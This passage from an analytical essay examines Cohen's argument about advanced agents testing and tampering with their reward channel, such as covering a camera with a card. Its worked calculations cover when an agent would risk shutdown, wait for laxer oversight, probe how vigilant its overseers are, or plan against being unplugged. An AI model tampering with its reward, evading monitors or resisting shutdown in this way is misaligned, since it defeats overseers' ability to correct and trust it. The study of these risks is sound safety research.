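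Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that avoids this trap. The agent estimates how many tests in a row it would take to change its mind and multiplies that number by the fee. It tests if the total is less than what it expects to lose by settling on its favorite option now. In the last example, the fees for two tests total about 1 and the agent expects to lose about 2 by settling on honest work, so it tests.

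Rules of thumb are necessary because the exact calculation quickly becomes impossible. When each option either gives a reward or doesn't, an exact planner has to consider roughly *n*^(2*K*) belief states for *K* options and *n* steps. One of the test problems had six options and 10,000 steps, which gives about 10^48 states. The rules based on the value of information did well in an environment where the agent had to pass through most of the states whatever it did, because agents using them did not pay to learn about those states. In another environment, a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, these agents paid too often, and when the fee was high, an agent that never paid to observe its reward did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues caution that their experiments were not a rigorous evaluation.

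### Whether an advanced agent would get this right

Cohen and colleagues assume (Assumption 2) that an advanced agent probably decides rationally what to find out. Cohen's main reason is that an agent that makes these decisions badly would find it hard to act extremely competently in the world. He told Hear This Idea that programmers could design this ability in, or a training process could stumble through possible strategies until it found one that planned this way. When an interviewer asked whether the assumption followed from the agent's ability to form hypotheses, Cohen said it had to be stated separately.

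Recent work with language models gives some support to the idea that a system performs better when it estimates the value of information well. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that decides whether to carry out an ambiguous request or ask the user what it means. The assistant generates possible answers, estimates how much better it would do after hearing them, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On a set of household planning tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% while asking about five times as many questions. Even a version of the assistant that always asked did slightly worse.

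The same experiments also count against the assumption. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models did not adapt their questions sensibly to the situation, and that they asked fewer questions when they spent more effort on reasoning. The models' general reasoning ability did not come with good judgment about seeking information, although Cohen expects ordinary progress to produce both. These were short tasks in which an assistant could ask a user about a request, so they are weak evidence about a much more capable agent with a long horizon.

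In 2022, Cohen estimated how often Assumption 2 might fail. He considered a future in which at least ten groups run very advanced long-term planning agents and make no attempt to avoid the assumptions of his argument. He gave a 40% chance that Assumption 2 fails for at least 40% of those agents, a 10% chance for at least 80%, and a 5% chance for at least 90%.

These are probabilities about shares of a population, so the first figure does not mean that any given agent has a 40% chance of planning badly. Together, the three figures imply that an agent picked at random would have between about a 20% and a 58% chance of violating the assumption. Cohen made the figures generous to anyone who hopes his argument is wrong, and he warned readers not to take them for his real beliefs. He conceded so much partly because developers often keep an agent close to imitating people, which might cause it to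 violate the assumption by accident. But his argument does not depend on most agents satisfying the assumption, because he thought a single agent that did could be enough for a catastrophe.

How rational an agent needs to be also depends on how close the decision is. At a credence of 0.25% and a horizon of 1,000, a small error would change the agent's decision but barely affect its expected reward. At a credence of 10%, the expected benefit is 20 and the expected loss is 0.45, so an agent could underestimate the benefit by a factor of forty and still correctly decide to test. Testing would be the wrong choice only if the agent lost more than 22 units of reward from a failed test, instead of 0.5. It takes nearly 28 steps of honest work to earn that much. An agent with a long horizon and serious doubt about where its reward comes from would therefore need only a crude sense of the value of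 information.

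## Whether such a test would be cheap and safe for the agent

A crude sense of the value of information is enough only if the agent loses little from a failed test. Cohen's argument assumes this (Assumption 4): under either hypothesis, the agent would lose little by running an experiment that separates the two.

### The cheapest available test

A test is cheap for the agent if at least one available method is cheap. Cohen pointed out in 2022 that any claim about how cheap a test is therefore implicitly depends on a search through a vast number of possible methods. Anyone who thinks the test is expensive has to rule out every cheap method, including those nobody has thought of, and Cohen puts the burden of proof on them. He doubts that human operators will be powerful and brilliant enough to block every cheap experiment by a very advanced agent.

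Suppose an agent can think of thirty ways to test its reward channel, and each has a one-in-ten chance of requiring little effort and risk. If those chances are independent, the agent has a 96% chance of finding at least one such test. But they may well not be independent. If the proximal hypothesis is true, every informative test makes the agent's reward differ from the number on the box, and an overseer who routinely compares the two might notice the difference whichever test the agent chose. Having more methods to choose from therefore helps the agent save time or materials much more than it helps the agent avoid detection.

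The test has to be cheap "according to both" hypotheses because the agent doesn't yet know which is true, and so it averages over them:

expected cost = *p* × (cost if the proximal hypothesis is true) + (1 − *p*) × (cost if the distal one is true)

Some tests would reduce the agent's reward under only one of the two hypotheses. For example, an agent running a hospital's power supply might have to leave the controls for an hour to reach the camera. It would lose no reward under the proximal hypothesis, since the camera will see whatever is on the paper. Under the distal hypothesis, its reward would fall along with the number on the box, and an agent with *p* = 0.10 gives that outcome nine-tenths of the weight.

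Cutting the wire has the opposite problem. If the distal hypothesis is true, the reward keeps matching the box and the agent loses nothing. If the proximal one is true, no reward arrives until somebody repairs the wire. If the repair takes 500 steps, the agent loses 400 units it could have earned by honest work. Even a one-in-ten chance of that means an expected loss of 40 units, twice what the agent could hope to gain from the answer over 1,000 steps.

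Cohen gave odds for Assumption 4 on the same terms as for Assumption 2. He allowed a 30% chance that the assumption fails for at least 30% of very advanced long-term agents, a 10% chance that it fails for at least 70%, and a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%. Together, these odds imply that a randomly chosen agent has between about a 14% and a 44% chance of violating it. The figures are a little lower than those for Assumption 2, but Cohen warned readers not to use the numbers to rank his real beliefs, because he had made them generous on purpose.

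### Reward, resources and lasting damage

A test can leave the agent worse off in several ways, and a long horizon makes up for some of these losses much better than for others.

The reward the agent forgoes during the test is the easiest loss to absorb. In the worked example, where honest work earns 0.8 a step, a failed test loses the agent 0.5 once, however many rewards follow. The loss would probably be even smaller with a real sheet of paper, because the state of the world would hardly change in the few seconds the agent was away from its work.

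Materials and energy matter to the agent only if it could have earned reward with them. When an interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested that the resources required might discourage an agent from building defenses against comets, Cohen replied that people intuitively feel that spending energy is bad, but that it is unclear how to build this intuition into an agent. An expected-reward maximizer would use a rare and valuable instrument for its test as readily as a sheet of paper if it had no better use for the instrument.

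Lasting side effects are more serious, since they reduce every later reward. Suppose the agent strains its robot arm while reaching for the camera, and its honest work then earns 0.77 a step instead of 0.8. At *p* = 0.10 and a horizon of 1,000, the agent would expect to lose about 27 units. The test was worth 19.55, so the agent should leave the camera alone. A longer horizon would not make the test worthwhile, because the damage would grow along with the benefit.

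The reaction of overseers can be a lasting side effect too, and the most severe one if they shut the agent down.

### Agents with no cheap test

The fewer rewards an agent cares about, the larger the share it loses if a test fails. An agent that cares about 1,000 rewards loses 1/1,600 of what steady work would bring, while one that cares about five loses an eighth. Cohen calls agents with such short horizons myopic and treats them as exceptions to Assumption 4, because an experiment takes up a larger fraction of the time they care about.

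An agent with no fixed horizon may instead give later rewards less weight. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, all future rewards together weigh as much as 100 rewards at full value, so the agent should test at a credence above 2.4%, as it would with a horizon of 100. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the total weight is 2, and the agent should test only at a credence above 56%.

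A short horizon also makes the agent less useful. Cohen thinks many people and organizations will want agents that plan over the long term, and he accounted for this in his odds. An agent that cares only about its next reward would not give up any reward to learn where its reward comes from, but it also would not care what its overseers did to it afterwards. If it already had 80% credence in the proximal hypothesis, it would expect a reward of 0.86 from covering the camera and 0.8 from working, so it would cover the camera even while its overseers watched.

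Some agents have no available action that would test the hypotheses. A chess program has about twenty moves at the start of a game, and none of them puts anything in front of a camera. Losing on purpose would teach it nothing, because the computer would record the loss correctly and both hypotheses would again predict the same reward. The program would need a game whose recorded result differed from the real one, which a programming error might provide. Otherwise it would have to influence the people watching, and Cohen remarked that it would be tricky to send them a message through pawn moves.

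One of Cohen's interviewers offered chess as an example of a setting where experiments are hard to run, which makes it an exception to Assumption 4. Cohen had used it as an exception to Assumption 3, which concerns the agent's initial credence. A program that has read about computers and cameras but can still only move chess pieces might fit only the interviewer's explanation, because it could take the proximal hypothesis quite seriously and have no means of testing it.

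Cohen later conceded that the original argument left out the assumption that the agent can arrange a test at all, which fails for an agent that no longer sees its rewards. He argued that the assumption of a small cost technically covers this case, since economists often treat the cost of something that doesn't exist as infinite, but he added that it would have been clearer to separate the existence of an experiment from its cost. The distinction matters in practice because designers who make a test expensive still have to worry about an agent with a longer horizon, whereas a longer horizon makes no difference if no test exists.

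### The chance of a shutdown

Let *q* be the chance that the test leads the overseers to shut the agent down for good, leaving it with no further reward. If it escapes this, it learns which hypothesis is true and acts accordingly, earning 0.8 + 0.2*p* a step on average. Over a long horizon the single loss of 0.5 hardly matters, so the comparison is

- with the test: (1 − *q*) × (0.8 + 0.2*p*) × *T*
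- without it: 0.8 × *T*

The horizon *T* appears on both lines and cancels, so the test is worthwhile only if

*q* < 0.2*p* / (0.8 + 0.2*p*)

At *p* = 0.5 the limit is about 11%. At *p* = 0.01 it is 0.25%, so an agent with that much doubt should keep working if it expects the overseers to respond to even one test in 400. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of shutdown, including the loss of 0.5.

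| Rewards the agent cares about (*T*) | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | never worthwhile | never worthwhile | 9.3% |
| 100 | never worthwhile | 1.9% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.19% | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25% | 2.4% | 11.1% |

Without any risk of shutdown, an agent with a horizon of a million would test at a credence of 0.00025%. The risk changes this because the agent could lose all its future reward by testing. With *p* = 0.10 and *q* = 5%, an agent with a horizon of 1,000 expects to gain about 20 units from the information and lose about 41 through shutdown. At a horizon of a million, it expects to gain about 20,000 and lose about 41,000. Both amounts grow a thousandfold, so the expected loss remains larger and the agent should decline the test at either horizon.

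A temporary punishment, by contrast, no longer deters the agent once its horizon is long enough. Suppose the overseers always notice a test, but respond only by suspending the agent for 100 steps. At *p* = 0.10, the agent loses about 82 units from the suspension, which is enough to deter an agent with a horizon of 1,000. An agent with a horizon of 10,000 expects to gain about 200 and would accept the suspension.

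The risk of shutdown also makes a high reward for honest work more effective at deterring tests. If honest work earned a reward of 0.99 per step instead of 0.8, an agent with a credence of 10% would test only if the chance of shutdown were below about 0.1%. Without the risk of shutdown, an agent with a long enough horizon would test even at this higher reward. But a higher reward also gives the agent more to lose from shutdown, whatever its horizon.

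The calculation so far assumes that once the agent has passed the test unnoticed, it can leave the card up for the rest of its horizon. But a card that stays up for a year is much easier to notice than one that stays up for a second. Let *s* be the chance that the agent could keep the card in place for good, and suppose that if it fails, the overseers shut it down almost at once. Even an agent that was certain of the proximal hypothesis would then expect an average reward of only *s* per step from the card. If *s* is below 0.8, the agent would get more reward by continuing to work, whichever hypothesis was true. Knowing which one was true would then be worth nothing to it, so it would have no reason to run the test even if nobody could ever detect it.

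When *s* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.10, the information has some value again, but the highest acceptable chance of shutdown during the test falls from 2.4% to 1.2%.

Cohen's remarks fit this analysis. He said on Hear This Idea that if an agent tried to maximize the number its camera recorded by any means short of taking over the world, people would object and turn it off, so this would be a poor way to secure long-term reward. He also said that an agent overwriting the memory cell that holds its reward would predict its own shutdown the next day. When an interviewer asked whether a moderately advanced agent might cause a smaller version of the same catastrophe, Cohen doubted that the argument would apply.

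He was speaking about agents that tamper for gain. But an agent that could not profit from tampering has no use for a test of whether tampering works, at least until its situation changes. Assumption 4 therefore depends more on the later assumptions than its place in the list suggests. The overseers' reaction to a test would do very little harm to an agent strong enough to defend the card against everyone (Assumptions 5 and 6), but a weaker agent might be shut down. Cohen's conclusion concerns only agents capable of taking over the world, so the risk of shutdown does not refute it. That risk does give less capable agents a reason to leave the reward channel alone, and people are likely to build many of those first.

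Shutdown deters an agent only if the agent takes it into account. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied agents whose actions a human or something else in the environment may override. Some standard kinds of agent ignore this possibility, which makes them corrigible (they don't resist correction). If such an agent also ignores the possibility of shutdown, it would test its reward channel as though *q* were zero, whatever the real chance, and wouldn't resist anyone who intervened.

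Cohen considered a deliberate version of this, in which designers have the agent assume in all its predictions that nobody presses the off-switch. He was not reassured, because the agent could still foresee someone unplugging or bombing it and would plan against that. It might also set up other systems that kept working after people switched it off.

### Smaller tests and later tests

A defender of Assumption 4 can reply that a test may last only a moment and look like one of the many small faults that equipment develops by itself, rather than like tampering. Cohen made a related point about a proposal to have a human approve each of the agent's actions. He thought this check would add very little protection against a dangerously advanced agent, because an agent that wanted to gain power would have to avoid looking suspicious anyway.

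This reply is reasonable for the test itself. It lowers *q*, and at a credence of 50% the agent could accept any chance of shutdown up to 11%. At lower credences it needs much more confidence that nobody will react. The agent also has to estimate *q*, and its decision depends on the average of its estimates. Suppose it thinks the overseers are equally likely to be careless, with no chance of responding, or vigilant, with a 10% chance. The average is 5%, so at *p* = 0.10 it should not test, even though it thinks that no one may well be looking. Overseers can therefore deter an agent without watching it all the time, as long as it can't tell when they are watching.

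An agent in this position would benefit from finding out which kind of overseers it has, so its curiosity about the camera gives it a reason to investigate them too. At a horizon of 1,000, knowing for certain would be worth about 10 units to it, since half the time it would discover that the test was safe.

Making the test small does not raise *s*, because overseers who ignore a card shown for a few seconds may still take down one that stays up for a year. An agent whose difficulty is keeping the card up therefore gains little from a more discreet way to find out that the card works.

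The other reply is that the agent can wait, since the question will be just as open later, when the agent may be more capable or the overseers more trusting. Suppose an agent has 100,000 rewards ahead of it and a credence of 10%, and a test now carries a 2% risk of shutdown. Testing now is about 360 units better than never testing. But if the agent expects the risk to fall to 1%, it would do better to wait for that, even for more than 69,000 steps. Waiting loses it only about 0.01 units a step, because honest work is nearly as rewarding as the gamble.

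This is a strong argument against testing early, and it complicates the claim that advanced agents will run the experiment. An agent could have every motive that Cohen describes and still not run it for most of its existence. People can also learn little from not seeing a test, because a waiting agent behaves exactly like one that is convinced of the distal hypothesis or one that has concluded that the risk will never be worth taking.

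The agent has reason to wait only if it expects testing to become less risky. Overseers may improve their monitoring as fast as the agent improves its abilities, in which case waiting would not help. If the agent expects monitoring to improve faster than its abilities, it has a reason to test sooner. Developers also replace old systems with new ones, so an agent that expects to be replaced soon cannot count on a safer opportunity later.

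If the agent eventually becomes too powerful for anyone to stop, *q* falls to 0 and *s* rises to 1. The agent can then run the test whenever it chooses, losing only the trivial amount of reward from the original example. Assumption 4 is very plausible for an agent this powerful, but by then the overseers can no longer use what the test reveals.

### Exploration that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning theory has long faced the problem that an agent may lose everything by trying something new. Much of that theory avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any situation to any other if it acts suitably. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that in such an environment "there is no such thing as real danger". An agent cannot return to work after a permanent shutdown,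 so the assumption fails for the camera.

Without it, they found that thorough exploration ends badly. They considered agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent's expected reward eventually approaches the best it could get from its current situation. To guarantee this, an agent must keep trying everything. However well things have gone, some neglected action might lead to much higher reward, and an agent that never took it would then fall short.

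Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment would give the agent nearly maximal reward forever, which they call the No Heaven Assumption. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or permanently lose every recognizable opportunity to cause it. They apply this to the agent's own destruction and conclude that the agent will eventually destroy itself or become unable to. They describe the second outcome as incapacitation because self-destruction takes so little power, noting that mental hospitals treat even pens as giving people the capacity for it, that an advanced agent incapable of it has lost much of its power to act.

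The guarantee of optimality still holds if the agent falls into a trap, because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its present position. Once trapped, the agent has nothing better available, so it is acting optimally.

Covering the camera is also an event, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent would eventually put something in front of the lens unless it first lost the ability to do so. A fixed chance of shutdown would not delay this indefinitely. The No Heaven Assumption would fail if a card could bring a reward of 1 forever, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter note that their results would still hold for all existing asymptotically optimal agents.

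There is no such guarantee for an expected-reward maximizer, which weighs the danger against the benefit and may decline forever. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the agent in Cohen's later argument would test. Thompson sampling can lead an agent to take risks that an expected-reward maximizer would refuse, because the agent draws one hypothesis at random and plans as though it were certain of it. If it draws the proximal hypothesis and could keep the card up afterwards, it would accept any chance of shutdown below 20%. An expected-reward maximizer averages over its hypotheses, and at a credence of 10% in the proximal one, it would accept only a chance below 2.4%. If the chance of shutdown is between those limits, an agent that uses Thompson sampling with the same credence has a better than 99% chance of taking the risk within fifty draws.

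Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed an agent, Mentee, that explores by sometimes handing control to a mentor. It does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes, it did better than the existing asymptotically optimal agents and its own rather weak mentor. But if the mentor never covers the camera, Mentee's uncertainty about its reward would remain unresolved.

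Agents at the other extreme never explore at all. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which gives some credence to every environment that a computer could simulate and maximizes expected reward. They showed that AIXI's behavior depends drastically on its prior, which is how it distributes that credence at the start. For any rule of conduct that a computer could follow, such as "work honestly and never touch the camera", they constructed a prior under which AIXI keeps to the rule as long as it expects doing so to yield more than some small amount of reward.

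The construction gives most of the agent's credence to an environment that behaves normally until the agent breaks the rule and then pays nothing forever, which they call hell. Let ε be the small amount of reward at which the agent's obedience ends. The hellish environment gets a share of 1 / (1 + ε) of the credence, and a normal mixture of environments gets the rest. Breaking the rule can earn reward only in the normal environments, where it earns at most 1 a step, so

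expected reward from breaking the rule ≤ ε / (1 + ε) < ε

With ε = 0.1, the agent is about 91% sure that disobedience leads to hell, so it expects at most 0.09 per step from disobeying, far less than the 0.8 from honest work. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic because fear of hell can make the agent conform to any ideology.

Obeying the rule never weakens the agent's fear of breaking it. While the agent obeys, the hellish environment and the normal ones predict the same observations and rewards, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. Honest work likewise leaves the agent's credence in the proximal hypothesis unchanged. The only action that would show whether either hypothesis is true is the one the agent fears, so it may never find out what its reward depends on.

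Such an agent follows the rules of probability and fits Cohen's assumption that advanced agents are rational about learning. It declines the test because it believes the test would lose it a great deal of reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that a dogmatic prior can prevent even a single exploratory action, and that any agent that averages over environments with irreversible outcomes can be given such a prior if its prior can be chosen freely. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as a remedy. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter expect agents that explore in this way to end up destroyed or incapacitated.

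An agent whose prior made it afraid to try anything new would not become very advanced, and Cohen similarly argues that dogmatism tends to damage general competence. A fear confined to the reward channel would do much less harm, and it would not have to be nearly as strong as in the construction. In the camera example, a 20% credence that covering the lens would end all future reward is enough to deter the agent at any value of *p*. Such a fear could be accurate if overseers did shut down agents that interfere with their rewards.

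An accurate fear, however, is easier to lose than a dogmatic one. The hellish environment matches the normal ones on everything an obedient agent could observe, so obeying never gives the agent evidence against it. Real overseers reveal how vigilant they are through the rest of their work, and an agent that watched them miss other faults for long enough would lower its estimate of *q* without ever touching the camera.

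## Why a cautious agent might not test

People might call an ordinary expected-reward maximizer cautious if it leaves the camera alone because it expects the overseers to react, but it would run the test if it came to think that nobody was watching. Two other kinds of caution change the agent's decision rule. A *risk-averse* agent dislikes spread in outcomes, so it may choose a safe plan over a gamble that would earn more on average. A *pessimistic* agent scores each plan by its worst plausible result, however probable the better results are.

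Suppose an agent has 10% credence in the proximal hypothesis and 1,000 rewards to come. Honest work earns 800 units for certain. Ignoring any chance of shutdown, a one-step test has a 10% chance of earning 1,000 and a 90% chance of earning 799.5. An expected-reward maximizer tests, because testing earns 19.55 more on average. A risk-averse agent gives the chance of 1,000 less weight than its probability, so it may or may not test. A pessimistic agent keeps working, because it compares only the worst outcomes, which are 799.5 from testing and 800 from working.

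### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The agent that Cohen and Hutter designed in 2020 is of the pessimistic kind. It has the usual list of world-models and revises their weights by Bayes' rule. A number β between 0 and 1 sets its degree of pessimism. At every step, the agent goes through the following procedure:

1. It ranks its world-models by weight and keeps the most probable ones, stopping as soon as their combined weight exceeds β.
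2. It works out the expected reward of each plan under each model it kept, and takes the lowest figure as the plan's score.
3. It finds the plan with the highest score.
4. It either takes that plan's next action or lets a mentor choose the action.

An agent with β = 0.95 therefore plans for the worst case among models that together hold at least 95% of its credence, and ignores the rest. A higher β makes the agent consider more models, so it is more likely that at least one of them predicts a bad result for any unfamiliar plan.

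The mentor may be a person or a program already known to be safe. The agent doesn't know how the mentor acts, so it keeps a second list of models, which describe the mentor's behavior. To decide whether to defer, it draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, according to its credences, and calculates the reward the mentor would get under that pair. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case score by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case score is zero. Cohen and Hutter scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1 and suggest drawing the margin uniformly from 0 to 2.

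Suppose the agent scores its own plan of honest work at 0.8 and has a 1% credence that the mentor would cover the camera for good. Once in 1,000 steps, it draws that mentor-model together with the proximal hypothesis, and the mentor appears to earn 1, which is 0.2 more than the agent's own plan. The margin required to hand over control is below 0.2 one time in ten, so the agent hands over control for this reason about once in 10,000 steps. If the mentor then keeps working, the agent lowers its estimate of the chance that the mentor would ever cover the camera. The pessimistic agent therefore leaves exploration to the mentor, and a mentor who is curious about the camera could run the experiment for it.

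### What Cohen and Hutter proved

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own choices earn at least as much expected reward as the mentor's would in the long run, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that if β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, although the mentor may. The designers don't have to describe the event or even know which events to worry about.

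The proof uses a copy of the true environment in which reward drops to zero forever once the event occurs. Until then, the copy keeps its weight relative to the true model, like the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. While the copy is on the agent's list of models, any plan that causes the event scores zero. A hell with very little weight can therefore deter a pessimistic agent, if β is high enough for the list to include it.

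How high β must be follows from the bound in the theorem:

chance that the agent ever causes the event first ≤ (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*)

Here *w* is the agent's initial weight on the true model, and *c* is the weight of the hellish copy as a fraction of *w*. Suppose the true model is the proximal hypothesis, with *w* = 0.10, and describing the hell takes ten extra bits, so *c* = 1/1,024. To guarantee a 99% chance that the agent never covers the camera first, the designers would need 1 − β to be about one in a million. At β = 0.999 the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing, although the agent might still behave well.

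Cohen and Hutter point out that the designers could increase *w* by letting the mentor act for a while before the agent takes over. This would help the agent identify most features of its environment, but it would not help with the camera, because honest work by the mentor would leave the weight of the proximal hypothesis at 0.10.

The theorems also assume that the true environment is among the agent's models and that the mentor's actual way of acting is among its mentor-models. Real rewards must always exceed some small positive number, so that the zero reward the agent imagines when planning never actually occurs. The theorem about new events also requires that a computation within the limits set for the agent's models could recognize the event. The comparison with the mentor holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long it takes. Nobody could run the full design with a rich set of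 models.

### The worst case of a test

The camera example needs only the distal and proximal hypotheses. If the agent assigns them credences of 90% and 10%, and β = 0.95, it keeps both, because the distal hypothesis's 90% falls short of the 95% threshold.

| Plan | Total if the proximal hypothesis is true | Total if the distal hypothesis is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.8*T* | 0.8*T* | 0.8*T* |
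| Test once, then choose | *T* | 0.8*T* − 0.5 | 0.8*T* − 0.5 |
| Cover the camera for good | *T* | 0.3*T* | 0.3*T* |

Honest work scores 0.5 higher than the test at every horizon. A longer horizon increases what the agent could gain if the proximal hypothesis is true, but the score doesn't include that gain. The credences don't affect the choice either, once both hypotheses are on the list. An agent with 50% credence in each hypothesis and a million rewards still to come would decline the test, although an expected-reward maximizer in the same position would expect to gain almost 100,000 units from it.

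Reducing the amount of reward this agent must give up to run the test would not give it a reason to test. Even if it could learn the answer without losing any reward, its worst case would be 0.8*T* whether or not it did, so it would be indifferent. If learning the answer took away even a thousandth of a unit of reward, the agent would decline.

In an informal appendix, Cohen and Hutter give the same reason why a pessimistic agent would leave its reward channel alone. If β is large enough to include both models, the agent cannot value tampering more highly than the benign model does, and that model predicts dissatisfied operators and a low reward. They do not regard this as settled, and they advise readers to take the worrying half of their argument more seriously than the reassuring half, "in the spirit of pessimism".

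### When the refusal breaks down

The agent in the table declines to cover the camera because its list of hypotheses includes the distal one. If the list no longer includes the distal hypothesis, an agent following the same rule will cover the camera. With two hypotheses, this happens once the agent's credence in the proximal one exceeds β.

Honest work never changes that credence, but other people's actions might. Suppose a technician calibrates the camera by holding up a card that reads "1" while the box reads 0.6, and forgets to mark the reward as false. With the same 1% chance of misreading as before, the agent's credence in the proximal hypothesis rises from 0.10 to 0.92. At β = 0.95 both hypotheses stay on the list, and the agent keeps working. If the technician makes the same mistake again, the credence passes 0.99 and the distal hypothesis drops out. Covering the camera now scores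 *T* and honest work scores 0.8*T*, so the agent covers the camera without having run a test of its own.

A richer set of models could still keep the agent from testing. For example, the reward might equal what the camera sees until the agent itself covers the lens, and be zero from then on. The technician's cards are consistent with that hypothesis. But if it takes ten more bits to describe than the proximal hypothesis, it has about a thousandth of the weight, so an agent with β = 0.95 would disregard it.

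The refusal also depends on honest work being equally good under both hypotheses. Suppose technicians are about to seal the camera permanently behind smudged glass, through which it will read 0.8 as 0.7. The agent has ten rewards left and can reach the lens for only one more step. If the proximal hypothesis is true, honest work earns 7.1 in total, because nine of the ten rewards will be 0.7. The pessimistic agent therefore tests, since a test earns at least 7.5. If the test shows that the card works, the agent leaves the card behind the glass. Otherwise, it takes the card down and goes back to earning 0.8.

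An expected-reward maximizer with a credence of 6% would not run the test, because it expects a reward of about 7.95 from honest work and 7.65 from the test. At this credence and β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent still has both hypotheses on its list, so it does run the test. Pessimism discourages a test only when the worst possible outcome involves testing, and encourages it when the agent has more to fear from remaining ignorant.

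### Whether it can be rational to refuse evidence

A risk-averse agent is harder to deter than a pessimistic one. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a decision rule that allows for risk aversion without going all the way to the worst case. For a gamble with two outcomes, the rule is

value = worse outcome + *r*(chance of the better outcome) × (difference between the outcomes)

The function *r* describes the agent's attitude to risk. If *r*(*x*) = *x*, the value is the ordinary average. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², a one-in-ten chance of an improvement counts for only one-hundredth of that improvement. Buchak's host explained in an interview on Preposterous Universe that this is different from a second million dollars being worth less to a person than the first. An agent that valued each extra unit of reward less would still average, but over adjusted amounts.

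Squaring the chance raises the credence at which the test becomes worthwhile:

| Rewards the agent cares about (*T*) | Expected-reward maximizer tests if *p* exceeds | Risk-averse agent, *r*(*x*) = *x*², tests if *p* exceeds | Pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 45% | never tests |
| 100 | 2.4% | 16% | never tests |
| 1,000 | 0.25% | 5.0% | never tests |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00025% | 0.16% | never tests |

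At a credence of 10% and a horizon of 1,000, the risk-averse agent values the test at about 801.5 and still runs it. If the horizon is long enough, this kind of caution doesn't stop the agent from testing.

Free information never harms an expected-reward maximizer that uses Bayes' rule. But Buchak argued in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that it is sometimes rational for a risk-averse agent not to look for more evidence before deciding, because the risk of being misled outweighs the possible benefit of being correctly informed.

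In the camera example, an agent has one reward to come and a credence of 50% in the proximal hypothesis. A technician offers a free opinion that is right 90% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. If the technician favors the proximal hypothesis, the agent's credence in it rises to 0.9. Even with *r*(*x*) = *x*², the agent then values covering the camera at 0.3 + 0.81 × 0.7 ≈ 0.87, so it covers the camera. If the technician favors the distal hypothesis, the agent works and earns 0.8.

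Before it listens, then, the agent faces a 45% chance of earning 1, a 50% chance of 0.8 and a 5% chance of 0.3. With three outcomes, the rule adds each improvement in turn, weighted by the squared chance of getting at least that much:

0.3 + 0.95² × 0.5 + 0.45² × 0.2 ≈ 0.792

Working without listening is worth 0.8, so the agent refuses the free opinion. An expected-reward maximizer would listen, because the average is 0.865.

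This preference looks irrational because the agent turns down the opinion to secure 0.8, even though it would value its position at 0.8 or more after hearing whatever the technician says. A defender can reply that the agent has to judge the whole gamble before it knows which opinion it will hear. If it listens, it has a 5% chance of being misled into earning 0.3, a risk it avoids by not listening. The agent could also avoid the problem by committing to work whatever it hears, but then the opinion would be useless to it.

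Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if the kind of risk avoidance Buchak defends is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even from the point of view of someone who cares about believing the truth. A reader who is sure that one should never avoid evidence could take this as a reason to reject Buchak's rule. However, they describe this sort of risk avoidance as widespread and intuitively rational, so rejecting it means criticizing the way many sensible people make decisions.

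Agents that represent their uncertainty by a set of probabilities, rather than a single one, can have similar trouble. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that such an agent is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to the agent's task. One reason is *dilation*, in which learning something makes the agent more uncertain. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, and offers the agent a bet that pays 3 if the fair coin lands heads and loses 1 if it lands tails. The bet is worth 1 on average. If the agent learns that the coins match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads becomes the other coin's unknown chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The range is the same if the agent learns that they differ. An agent that goes by the worst case would refuse the bet after either answer, so it does better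 not to ask whether the coins match. In a 2008 paper, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also examined decision rules that can lead agents with sets of probabilities to prefer ignorance.

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a related inconsistency, although it doesn't avoid evidence because of it. The agent scores a plan as though it would follow that plan to the end, but it redraws its list of models at every step. When β = 0.8 and the technician's opinion is available, the agent starts with both hypotheses on its list. A plan to follow the technician's advice scores 0.75 in the worst case, so the agent intends to work regardless of what the technician says. If the technician then favors the proximal hypothesis, the agent's credence in it rises to 0.9, the distal hypothesis drops off the list, and the agent covers the camera instead. Overseers who had inspected its plan would have wrongly expected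 it to work.

These disputes matter for Cohen's Assumption 2, about rational learning. If decision theorists such as Buchak are right, an agent can fully understand the drawbacks and benefits of a test and still rationally decline to run it. The assumption then has to include a claim about the agent's attitude to risk. For agents with long horizons, that claim can be fairly weak. Moderate risk aversion would not stop them from testing, so the claim only has to rule out something close to worst-case reasoning.

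### What pessimism gives up

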